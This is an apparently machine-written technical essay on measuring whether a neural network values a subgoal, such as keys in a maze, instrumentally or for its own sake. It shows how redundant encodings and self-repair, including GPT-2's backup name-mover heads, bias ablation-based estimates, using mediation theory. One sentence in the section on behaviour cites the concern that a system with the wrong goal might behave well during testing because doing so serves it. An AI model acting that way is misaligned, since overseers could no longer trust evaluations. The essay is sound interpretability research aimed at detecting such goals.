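# Self-repair and duplicated goal encodings as a source of bias in measuring how far a subgoal's value depends on its end

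## What it means to measure a subgoal's dependence on its end

An agent values something instrumentally when it values it as a means to something else, and terminally when it values it for its own sake. The distinction comes from moral philosophy, but it also matters for trained neural networks, which learn to favour intermediate outcomes that lead to what their training rewarded. Researchers would like to know which of these subgoals a network would drop if it no longer had the end they serve. One way to find out is to remove the network's internal representation of that end and measure how much of the subgoal's value disappears. This test is biased because the network may hold the same information in more than one place, or its remaining parts may compensate for the removed part, an effect known as self-repair. In either case, too little of the value disappears, and the subgoal looks more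 terminal than it is.

The running example is an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while a key on its own earns nothing. The key is the subgoal, and the opened chest is the *end*, the outcome that may be why the agent values the key.

### Means, ends and mixtures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the distinction by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. The chain has to stop somewhere, at a thing whose goodness does not come from anything further, and everything before it has only derived goodness. The entry is about what is good, not what a network in fact favours, but the same structure applies. If the agent favours keys only because of chests, the value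 of the key is derived.

A single thing can have both kinds of value at once. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, and its worth lies in what it buys. Yet people come to want to have money, often more than they want to spend it, and that desire can grow while their desires for the things it buys weaken. Even a miser presumably buys bread, so he values money in both ways. *Terminality*, the degree to which an agent values something for its own sake, is therefore a quantity to estimate, since a yes-or-no answer would lose information.

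Mistaking a means for an end can cause harm. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may love ice cream but be watching her health, and the assistant should cook differently in each case. The paper argues that common methods for learning people's goals from their choices cannot distinguish the two cases, and it constructs a simple environment in which an assistant that treats means as ends brings about very bad outcomes. The assistant could ask Alice why she chose vegetables, but an experimenter studying a network needs another way to tell whether it values something as a means or as an end.

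### Why behaviour does not settle it

The maze with keys and chests comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys had no chest to open. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe training levels on which every policy that is best for a proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so these levels provide no signal against the proxy. "Get every key" comes close to being such a proxy when chests are plentiful, so training had given the agent little reason to do otherwise.

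A well-chosen change of environment can therefore reveal a lot. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through small grids written out as text. When a locked door blocked the goal, the model picked up the key in 100% of runs. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That may be right, but we cannot tell from the runs alone whether the model wanted the key, expected a use for it, or just had a habit of moving towards keys.

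*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward function only up to "potential shaping" and changes in situations that the optimal agent never reaches. Potential shaping gives each situation a score and adds the change in that score to the reward at each step. If the score is the number of keys the agent holds, the agent gains a point for each key it picks up and loses that point when it spends the key or the episode ends. If it starts with no keys, the points cancel over the episode, and the best course of action doesn't change. Two agents, one with a reward for picking up keys as such and one without, would therefore take the same routes.

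An observer who can redesign the environment at will can learn more about an agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that such experiments can in principle identify the goal if, among other things, the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly. They doubt that language-model agents meet those conditions. They also raise the safety concern that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during a test because doing so is useful to it.

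If a programmer had written the agent by hand, one could check the code for an entry for keys in its utility function. A trained network has only weights and activations to inspect, so the experimenter has to change something inside it and observe the effect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this worked on an agent that pushes boxes to targets. The experimenters added the agent's own representations of "never" and of a direction such as "down" at chosen squares of the board, and its internal plan changed accordingly.

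### The causal model

The framework for such experiments is causal mediation analysis, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use to organise research on the inner workings of language models. A *mediator* is an internal component, or a set of components, through which a cause affects an output. For the key, the model has three variables:

- $X$, the cue: 1 if the maze contains a chest, 0 if it does not.
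- $M$, the *represented end*: the network's internal encoding of the chest. Write $m_1$ for the value it takes when the chest is there and $m_0$ for its value when the chest is absent.
- $Y$, the *subgoal value*: a number read from the network that indicates how strongly it favours getting the key.

The cue affects $M$, which affects $Y$. The cue may also affect $Y$ through routes that bypass $M$, and these routes cause most of the trouble.

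Two of the variables can be defined in more than one way. $Y$ could be a value estimate or a preference among actions, and these can disagree within one agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a coin that always lay by the wall at the end of the level. The agent had a critic, which estimates how good a situation is, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases. Any measured dependence is therefore specific to the read-out used for $Y$.

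There may be no such thing as $M$. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumption, made by mechanistic approaches, that goals correspond to distinct internal states which a probe can measure. If an agent's pursuit of chests is spread across its whole computation, an experimenter who tries to remove "the chest encoding" removes only part of what produces that pursuit, or something else entirely.

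*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input (*resample ablation*). In the maze, the experimenter runs the network on a copy of the maze without the chest, records $m_0$, and writes it into the run where the chest is present. This is usually written $do(M = m_0)$, where "do" marks a value the experimenter has imposed. Mueller and colleagues stress that these replacements are different operations and will pick out different components as important. The encoding may never be zero in normal running, in which case the network's response to zero is hard to interpret. The resampled value at least means "no chest".

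The *total effect* of any such change is what happens when everything downstream can respond. The *direct effect* is what happens when everything else stays fixed at its original value. The *indirect effect* is the part that comes only through other components. The table gives all three effects for removing the cue and for ablating $M$ with the cue in place. In the ablation case, $r$ denotes the other components' values before the ablation and $r'$ their values afterwards. A positive number means lost value.

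| Effect | Taking away the cue, $Y(x, m)$ | Ablating $M$, $Y(m, r)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(1, m_1) - Y(0, m_0)$ | $Y(m_1, r) - Y(m_0, r')$ |
| Direct | $Y(1, m_1) - Y(0, m_1)$ | $Y(m_1, r) - Y(m_0, r)$ |
| Indirect | $Y(1, m_1) - Y(1, m_0)$ | $Y(m_1, r) - Y(m_1, r')$ |

One experiment can go by two names, which are easy to confuse. Writing $m_0$ into the run with the chest gives both the indirect effect *of the cue* through $M$, which Mueller and colleagues use to score a mediator, and the total effect *of the ablation*. The cue's direct and indirect effects need not add up to its total effect, since the two routes can interact.

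### Goal dependence

*Goal dependence* is the share of the subgoal value that disappears when the end is removed from the whole network:

$$\text{goal dependence} = \frac{Y_{\text{with end}} - Y_{\text{without end}}}{Y_{\text{with end}}}$$

If the key is worth 10 with the chest and 2 without it, its goal dependence is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the goal-independent part. The grid experiment of Arghal and colleagues gives a rough behavioural analogue. If the subgoal's value is the rate of key pickup and the end is getting through the door, goal dependence is (100 − 17) / 100, or 0.83.

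The ratio only makes sense if the measure of the key's value is zero when the agent does not favour the key at all. A critic's raw output does not meet this condition, because it also counts everything else that is good about the situation. The natural fix is to subtract the critic's estimate for the situation without a key from its estimate for the same situation with a key in hand. Even then, the ratio can exceed 1 if the agent starts to avoid keys once the chest is gone, and it becomes unstable when the agent hardly favoured the key to begin with.

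Deleting the chest from the maze is sometimes a better experiment than ablation. But deleting it changes the scene in other ways, and the agent may still represent a chest that it can no longer see. Many ends that people worry about in more capable systems, such as approval or continued operation, are also not objects that an experimenter can remove from the input.

### What the remainder could mean

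The inference at issue has two steps. The first is that if some of the subgoal's value remains after the end's encoding is removed, that remaining value does not depend on the end. The second is that if it does not depend on the end, the agent values the subgoal for its own sake.

The second step can fail even when the measurement is perfect. Because keys came before rewards over many training episodes, the network may have learned to assign a high value to any key it sees, whether or not there is a chest. Such a *cached habit* was learned because of the end but no longer depends on it. Mill saw the same thing in people, who "may will from habit what" they no longer desire for itself. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes a related division in recent work on human decision-making, between the expected value of actions as means and the intrinsic reward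 of outcomes. A cached habit belongs with the expected value of actions, although in an ablation experiment it leaves the same remainder as terminal value would.

Telling pursuit from reflex requires other evidence, such as whether the agent finds new ways to get keys when the old ones stop working. Langosco and colleagues' agent showed signs of both. It steered competently through unfamiliar mazes to reach surplus keys, which looks like pursuit. But it also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, because the game displays the inventory in a corner of the screen. That looks more like a reflex triggered by the picture of a key.

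Psychologists face a version of this problem with animals, and their standard tool is outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, the experimenters let them feed for 45 minutes on either that flavour or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing, so the food's current value was guiding their behaviour. Pressing that continues despite devaluation counts as habit. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. It would therefore be rash to assume that whatever survives in a heavily trained network must be habit.

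The failure of the first step also has a close counterpart in the devaluation literature. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the experimenter devalues the outcome only poorly, goal-directed actions look like habits, because the subject still wants the outcome and acts accordingly. Similarly, partly removing an end from a network would make a subgoal look less dependent on that end than it is, and there are signs that ends can be hard to remove. Arghal and colleagues could decode the goal's approximate location from a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B. But when they replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, the model's choice of action changed only if they replaced them in all layers at once. They call these tests preliminary, and because the tests concerned locations in a grid, they provide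 little direct evidence about what the model values.

The inference assumes that the removed component was the only carrier of the end and that nothing else in the network responded to its removal. In the earlier example, the key is worth 10 with the chest and 2 with the end truly gone. If the experimenter ablates $M$ and reads a value of 5, the measured goal dependence is 0.5 instead of the true 0.8, and the part of the value that looks terminal is two and a half times its true size. Two different mechanisms could produce this same reading. A second encoding of the chest may have been carrying the other 3 points all along, or $M$ may have carried all 8 and other components restored 3 of them after it was removed. In the second case, the ablation had a direct effect of 8 and an indirect effect of −3.

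## Mediation theory with more than one mediator, 1992 to 2018

Medical statisticians faced duplicate routes and compensating responses long before researchers began ablating neural networks. They want to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, but a treatment often affects the outcome by several routes. Between 1992 and 2018, they defined indirect effects for cases where the effects along these routes do not simply add up. Their definitions apply to neural networks almost unchanged and can be used to calculate how much a single ablation underestimates goal dependence.

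### Effects in systems that are not linear

In a linear model, the effect along each route through the causal diagram is easy to calculate. It is the product of the coefficients on the route's arrows, and the effects of all the routes add up to the total effect. Robins and Greenland (1992), working in epidemiology, gave an analysis that also covers nonlinear models. It is based on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to the same person under other conditions. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) extended the idea to diagrams with many routes.

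Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To measure the drug's direct effect, one could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare outcomes with and without the drug. Pearl calls this the *controlled* direct effect, and in a nonlinear system it depends on the aspirin dose. The *natural* direct effect keeps each patient at the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug. A manufacturer trying to eliminate the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because it predicts whether the drug would still work without that side effect.

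The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding other variables fixed never blocks the drug's own action on the disease. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they were on the drug. Any change in the disease must then come from the extra aspirin the drug would have led them to take, and this change is called the natural indirect effect.

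Resample ablation applies the same idea to a network by giving the encoding the value it would have had without the chest. Replacing the encoding with zero is closer to a controlled intervention.

### Two sizes for one indirect effect

Pearl's recipe starts from the untreated patient. It could equally start from the treated one, who would get the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The same choice exists for the maze, with the cue $X$, the represented end $M$ and the subgoal value $Y$ as before:

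$$E_{\text{absent}} = Y(0, m_1) - Y(0, m_0)$$

$$E_{\text{present}} = Y(1, m_1) - Y(1, m_0)$$

For $E_{\text{absent}}$, the experimenter takes a maze without a chest, writes in the encoding of a chest, and measures how much subgoal value this restores. $E_{\text{present}}$ is the loss from ablating the encoding in a maze with a chest. Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, call the version from the absent state the pure indirect effect and the version from the present state the total indirect effect. Subtracting one from the other gives

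$$E_{\text{present}} - E_{\text{absent}} = Y(1, m_1) - Y(1, m_0) - Y(0, m_1) + Y(0, m_0)$$

The right-hand side is the *interaction* between the cue's other routes and the encoding. Relative to the maze without a chest, changing both the cue and the encoding adds $Y(1, m_1) - Y(0, m_0)$, changing the cue alone adds $Y(1, m_0) - Y(0, m_0)$, and changing the encoding alone adds $Y(0, m_1) - Y(0, m_0)$. Subtracting the two separate changes from the joint change gives the expression above. If it is zero, restoring and ablating give the same answer; otherwise, the importance of the encoding depends on the state from which the experimenter starts.

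Epidemiologists treat this difference as a separate quantity, the "mediated interaction." In *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, smoking widens small veins in the eye, and the wider veins are the candidate mediator. The pure indirect effect is the part of smoking's effect on stroke that passes through the wider veins alone. The mediated interaction is the part that needs both the wider veins and the smoking that caused them. Their sum is the indirect effect measured from the exposed state. The mediated interaction can be negative, and it is negative when encodings are redundant.

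Pearl also proves how direct and indirect effects fit together. The total effect of a change equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up in the usual way. In general, an effect measured from one state has to pair with an effect measured from the other. The value that survives an ablation then splits into two parts:

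$$Y(1, m_0) = Y(0, m_0) + \big[\,Y(1, m_0) - Y(0, m_0)\,\big]$$

The first term is the true goal-independent part, assuming that taking the chest out of the maze removes the end from the whole network. The bracket is the natural direct effect of the chest, which is its effect on the key's value by routes other than $M$. An experimenter who treats the whole remainder as goal-independent therefore counts the effect through those other routes as value that the key would have without the chest.

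The two versions can differ by the entire effect of the treatment. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on him, because without it he would have taken no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for him, the indirect effect from the untreated state is also zero, even though the treatment cures him. From the treated state, removing either the treatment or the aspirin while keeping the other undoes the entire cure. The pattern reverses when either route is sufficient by itself. Removing one route from the treated state then has no effect, while restoring one from the untreated state produces the full effect. Later work on neural networks calls the first pattern an AND gate and the second an OR gate.

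### Testing mediators one at a time

Imai and Yamamoto (2013) proposed analysing each mediator separately when the mediators do not affect each other. Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues (2018), in *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related*, argue that this biases the estimate of the direct effect, because the estimate then includes the indirect effects through all the other mediators. In the maze, an experimenter who tests one encoding of the chest would count any effect through a second encoding as part of the direct effect.

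One remedy is to treat all the mediators as a single set. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, describe earlier work in which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt did this, defining one indirect effect through the whole set and one direct effect that bypasses it. Vansteelandt and Daniel point out that this gives no insight into the separate pathways. That hardly matters for goal dependence, where the quantity of interest is how much of the subgoal's value disappears when the end is removed from every encoding. But the experimenter still has to know which encodings belong in the set.

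Taguri, Featherstone and Cheng (2018), in *Causal mediation analysis with multiple causally non-ordered mediators*, connect the separate effects with the joint one. Even when two mediators do not affect each other, their separate indirect effects need not add up to the joint effect, and the interaction between them makes up the difference. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two encodings of the chest, each equal to 1 when it has its chest-present value and 0 when it has its chest-absent value. Write $Y(p, q)$ for the subgoal value, and ignore all other routes from the chest. The three-way decomposition is then

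$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big] + \big[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\big] + I$$

$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The brackets are the effects of restoring each encoding alone. We can also write the joint effect in terms of ablations, and then the interaction changes sign:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] + \big[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\big] - I$$

If the two encodings are redundant, $I$ is negative. The effects of restoring each encoding separately then add up to more than the joint effect, and the effects of ablating each separately add up to less than it by the same amount.

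Besides interaction, a chain of mediators can also keep separate effects from adding up. An encoding in an early layer may supply one in a later layer, so that the chest's influence passes through both. Ablating either one then removes the whole influence, and adding the two losses counts one route twice. *Disentangling indirect effects through multiple mediators without assuming any causal structure* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2021) notes that indirect effects can sum to more than the total if each mediator's effect is defined to include every path through it. A sum that is too large could therefore come from a chain or from restoring duplicates. Ablation distinguishes the two cases, because removing any link in a chain causes a large loss, while removing one duplicate does not.

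### Three networks with the same goal dependence

Suppose the key is worth 10 points when the maze contains a chest. Of these, 6 depend on the goal and 4 do not, so the true goal dependence is 60%. A network could carry the 6 goal-dependent points in at least three ways.

- **(A) Two active duplicates.** Both encodings work in the intact network, and either one is enough: $Y = 4 + 6\max(P, Q)$.
- **(B) A primary encoding and a dormant backup.** The primary supplies all 6 points. If the experimenter ablates it while the chest is still in view, the backup restores 70% of them.
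- **(C) Three additive carriers.** Each supplies 2 points, whatever the others are doing: $Y = 4 + 2P + 2Q + 2R$.

The table gives the results of four experiments as percentages of the intact value, which is 10. "Frozen" means the experimenter holds every other encoding at its value from the intact run. In (B), the encoding under test is the primary.

| Network | Ablate one | Ablate one, others frozen | Restore one without a chest | Remove all |
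|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Active duplicates | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| (B) Dormant backup | 18% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| (C) Additive carriers | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Only the last column is right for all three. In (A), the two ablations sum to 0% and the two restorations to 120%, but the correct figure is 60%. The interaction, 10 − 10 − 10 + 4 = −6, accounts for both errors. Adding it to the two restorations of 6 gives the correct joint effect of 6. The interaction also makes the effect measured for each duplicate depend on the order of the experiments. If the experimenter ablates the duplicates one after the other, the first ablation has no effect and the second reduces the outcome by 6, whichever duplicate goes first. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, define indirect effects through a similar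 sequence of changes and check their results by putting the mediators in different orders.

In (B), ablating the primary removes 6 points and the backup returns 4.2, so the value falls from 10 to 8.2. The key's value therefore appears to be 18% dependent on the goal, when the true figure is 60%. Restoring the primary in a maze without a chest gives the correct 60%, because the backup has no chest to respond to. The effects of ablation and restoration differ by 4.2 points, the amount the backup returned.

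Freezing the other encodings corrects the estimate in (B), because the backup stays dormant and the full loss becomes visible. It does not correct the estimate in (A), because the frozen duplicate keeps its existing activity, which was already enough to supply all 6 points. The bias can therefore be severe without any self-repair. For the same reason, a direct effect of zero does not show that an encoding is irrelevant to the goal.

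The carriers in (C) do not interact, so their separate results add up to the right total. If any number of additive carriers supply $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$ of an intact value $V$, ablating each in turn gives $g_1/V, g_2/V, \dots, g_n/V$, and the sum is the true goal dependence. Spreading out an encoding therefore doesn't bias the total as long as the effects add. An experimenter who found only one of the three carriers would still wrongly report 20%. But each carrier has an effect when ablated alone, so a patient search that ablates one component at a time finds all three, whereas the same search in (A) finds nothing.

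The bias arises when two encodings duplicate each other's function, which depends on how the rest of the network uses them. Two encodings could hold identical information about the chest, but if a later component averages them, each supplies 3 points and the effects add. Reading the chest's presence from two places in a network is therefore a reason to suspect redundancy, but it doesn't establish it.

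### The size of the bias

The result for the dormant backup generalises. Let $V$ be the intact subgoal value and $D$ the true goal dependence, so that $DV$ is the part that depends on the end. The primary encoding supplies all of $DV$, and ablating it with everything else frozen would remove that amount. If other components restore a share $s$ of the loss, the net loss is $DV - sDV$. Dividing by $V$ gives

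$$D_{\text{est}} = D\,(1 - s)$$

With $D = 0.6$ and $s = 0.7$, $D_{\text{est}}$ is the 18% from the example. The part that looks goal-independent is $1 - D_{\text{est}} = (1 - D) + sD$, which exceeds the part that is goal-independent by $sD$.

The error is largest for the subgoals that depend most on their ends. If the agent values the key only because of the chest, then $D = 1$, and a backup that restores 70% makes the key look 70% goal-independent. If the agent values the key independently of the chest, then $D = 0$ and the estimate is correct. Backups can also reverse a ranking. A subgoal with 90% dependence and 70% restoration has a measured dependence of 27%, below one with 40% dependence and no backup.

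In principle, one could measure the restored share $s$ and divide the estimate by $1 - s$ to recover the true dependence $D$, but this magnifies small errors when the backup is strong. If the estimate is 18% and $s$ is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, $D$ could be anywhere from 45% to 90%. If the backup restores everything, the estimate is zero for every value of $D$, and no correction can recover $D$.

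The formula also has two conditions. One is that the primary encoding supplies exactly $DV$ when everything else is frozen. Suppose instead that it supplies 9 points while a *counterweight*, a component that always opposes its signal, subtracts 3. Ablating the primary loses 9 points but also stops the counterweight, which returns 3. The net loss of 6 is correct, even though a third of the direct loss has come back. Dividing by $1 - s$ here would raise a correct 60% to a false 90%. To infer bias from a measured recovery, the experimenter therefore also has to know whether the other component was opposing the primary all along or became active only after the ablation.

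The other condition is that the restored value comes from the end. Suppose a habit of collecting keys fills the gap, and the network suppresses this habit while its chest encoding is active. The habit would also take over in a maze with no chest, so removing the end from the whole network would leave 8.2, not 4, and the true goal dependence would be 18%. In the ablation alone, this network looks the same as one with a chest-dependent backup. Running it on a maze without a chest would distinguish them, if the experimenter can remove the end from the input.

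### When mediators vary together

Vansteelandt and Daniel address a problem that the maze example avoids. Natural effects combine a patient's outcome under treatment with the same patient's mediator under no treatment. Nobody can observe both, and with several mediators the assumptions needed to estimate such combinations become very strong. They therefore replace the individual's mediator value with a random draw from the distribution of values among similar people, and call the results *interventional effects*. With two mediators, the total effect divides exactly into a direct effect, an effect through each mediator, and a fourth term for how the treatment changes the dependence between the mediators.

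Vansteelandt and Daniel illustrate the method with registry data on 29,580 women in England who had invasive breast cancer, comparing women from affluent areas with the rest. One year after diagnosis, 95.9% of the better-off women and 93.2% of the others were alive. The estimated total effect was 2.8 percentage points. Age and stage at diagnosis accounted for 0.7 points, and treatment separately for only 0.02. Another 0.7 came through the dependence of treatment on age and stage, because poorer women with advanced cancer were especially unlikely to have major surgery. The remaining 1.3 came by other routes. Vansteelandt and Daniel say the analysis is mainly illustrative, but it shows that a quarter of an effect can come through two mediators jointly rather than through either alone.

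A backup that takes over when the primary fails would produce such a term. If the primary encoding works in only half of the mazes with a chest, the backup works in exactly the other half, and either supplies the full 6 points, then the key is always worth 10. If the experimenter instead switches each encoding on at random in half of the runs, independently of the other, both are off in a quarter of runs and the key's average value falls to 8.5. Introducing the primary first divides the 6 points into 3 for the primary, 1.5 for the backup and 1.5 for the fact that one works exactly when the other doesn't.

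The mutual-dependence term isn't a general test for redundancy, though. In the network with two active duplicates, each encoding has a fixed value once we know whether there is a chest, so the two can't vary together. The term is therefore zero, even though the interaction is −6. A backup that is never needed during normal running can be found only by intervention, because it leaves no trace in any number of intact runs.

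### Which worries disappear in a network

Most of the difficulty in the statistical literature comes from limits on experiments with people. Pearl reports Robins and Greenland's observation that measuring a natural direct effect would require testing the same group both with and without treatment. An experimenter can do this with a network by running it twice on the same maze from an identical starting state. Abécassis and colleagues write that the outcomes combining one treatment with the mediator value from another "can never be observed", but an experimenter can produce one in a network by overwriting a single activation.

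Confounding mostly goes away for the same reason. In a study of patients, an unmeasured trait might affect both the mediator and the outcome, so the analyst has to assume that adjusting for measured traits is enough. When the experimenter sets the encoding directly, nothing else determines its value in that run. The experimenter also doesn't need a statistical model of the outcome. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Zhou and Wodtke (2025) fit models to data, including neural networks, to simulate what would have happened under other conditions. A researcher studying a trained network already has the system that such a model would have to approximate.

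With access to a network's internal connections, researchers can measure even the effects along particular paths. When one mediator affects another, isolating a single path can require the earlier mediator to have one value when it influences the outcome and a different value when it influences the later mediator. Loh and colleagues use the established name for such a variable, a "recanting witness", and explain that it makes the effect impossible to estimate from data without strong assumptions. Pearl had already defined path-specific effects by choosing which inputs to change separately for each component, and researchers can carry out that definition literally in a network.

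Interaction between mediators remains even with perfect access to the network, because it comes from how the network computes. The measured share for each of the two duplicates would still be 0%. The list of mediators may also be incomplete.

Two assumptions from the statistical work can fail for encodings in a network. Abécassis and colleagues require that every mediator value has some chance of occurring under each treatment. A visible chest together with an encoding that means "no chest" may have no chance of occurring naturally. The experimenter can force the combination, but the response might be an artefact of a state the network was not trained to handle. Zhou and Wodtke assume that a mediator does not come in several versions with different effects. The different kinds of ablation violate this assumption, since each is a different version of "removing" an encoding.

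Averaging over many mazes can hide the problem completely. Suppose that either of two encodings is enough in half of the mazes, and both are necessary in the other half. Ablating one encoding lowers the score by 0 points in the first half and 6 in the second, an average of 3. Restoring one raises the score by 6 points in the first half and 0 in the second, also an average of 3. The encodings therefore appear to have additive effects of 3 points each, although their effects are not additive in any maze. It is safer to compare ablation with restoration within each maze.

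Checking every combination of encodings would in principle reveal every interaction, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Jérolon and colleagues count $2^K$ different direct effects for $K$ mediators that are each either on or off. Testing 20 candidate encodings would require more than a million combinations.

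## Backup heads and path patching in language models, 2020 to 2023

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020, using it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find which parts of a model carry gender bias. Two years later, researchers studying a small model found components that take over a task when an experimenter disables the components that normally do it. They also introduced path patching, a technique that stops other components from responding to an ablation. These experiments were all about how language models choose the next word. None involved a goal, so applying the findings to the value of a subgoal is an inference.

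### Gender bias in GPT-2

After "The nurse said that", OpenAI's GPT-2 gave "he" a 3.1% probability of being the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out which components contribute to this change, they kept the sentence about the nurse but set one component to the value it has in the sentence about the man. In the maze, this would be like writing the encoding of a chest into a maze without one.

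The researchers tested two kinds of mediator. One was the neuron, a single number in the model's internal state at the word "nurse". The other was the *attention head*, a component that gives each earlier word a weight and brings information from those words to the current one. GPT-2 small, the version used in most of the work below, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. To test the heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and swapped the heads' attention weights.

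Across five sizes of GPT-2, the sum of the effects of changing each attention head separately predicted the effect of changing all heads together to within 11.3%. If many heads had been duplicates, the sum would have been far too large. But this was a favourable case for adding separate effects. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that swapping a single pronoun barely changes the components' activations, which keeps any interaction between them small.

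For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other. Some of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio, though. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 131. On a logarithmic scale, the same neurons wouldn't interact. Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures, so the scale may not be the whole explanation. Anyone measuring a subgoal's value also has to choose a scale, because two encodings can interact on one scale and have additive effects on another.

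Vig and colleagues also built sets of heads step by step and found that changing 10 of the 144 was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. For neurons, changing 4% was enough. Such a set can leave out components that matter. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so the ten matched a total that those heads had already lowered. A second set, which nobody has looked for, could also reproduce the full effect.

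### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from beginning to end. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause.

The performance measure was the difference between the logits of the two names, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Over 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

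Removing a head meant replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name is present, but not which name appeared twice in the original sentence.

The circuit they found has 26 heads and works in roughly three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
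3. Three *name-mover heads*, in layers 9 and 10, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues separately tested whether name movers copy names by feeding them the internal states of various names. The right name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two *negative name movers*, which attend to the same name but lower its score. They speculated that these heads help the model avoid being confidently wrong.

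In the first step, two groups of heads use different mechanisms to signal that John's name has appeared before. The groups carry much the same information, but they were not redundant when Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit by knocking out all other heads. Removing either group then brought the logit difference below 1.

### The heads that took over

Each type of head in the circuit had several copies. To check that they had found them all, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

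Someone who ran only this experiment would conclude that the name movers supply about a twentieth of the model's preference for "Mary". When the researchers disabled the name movers and searched again, they found other heads writing the correct name to the output. Of those that did not already belong to another group, they kept the eight with the largest effects and called them *backup name movers*. The cut-off, which they describe as arbitrary, was an effect of at least 2%.

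Of the eight backup heads, four behaved much like ordinary name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. Another favoured the repeated name, and the last attended to its second occurrence and wrote against the name. In the isolated circuit, the logit difference was 2.11 with the three name movers removed. Removing six of the backups as well, one after another, lowered it to 0.81. No single removal lowered it by more than 0.42, so their effect was spread across several heads.

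Backups accounted for only part of the recovery. Once the name movers were removed, the negative name movers suppressed the correct name less, and one of them began to promote it. In this report's terms, they had been acting at least partly as counterweights. The 5% figure combines the backups' contribution with this change, so it can't measure how strong the backups are.

There is also reason to doubt that all eight are backups in the strict sense, meaning dormant heads that become active in response to the ablation. Two of them are in layer 9. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and no name mover is in an earlier layer, so removing the name movers cannot change what these two heads write. Their effect on the output could still change, because later parts of the model process what they write.

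Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But in 2023 researchers found the same kind of compensation in a language model trained without dropout. Dropout might also lead a network to spread a task over several additive carriers, which would not explain why some heads do little until others fail.

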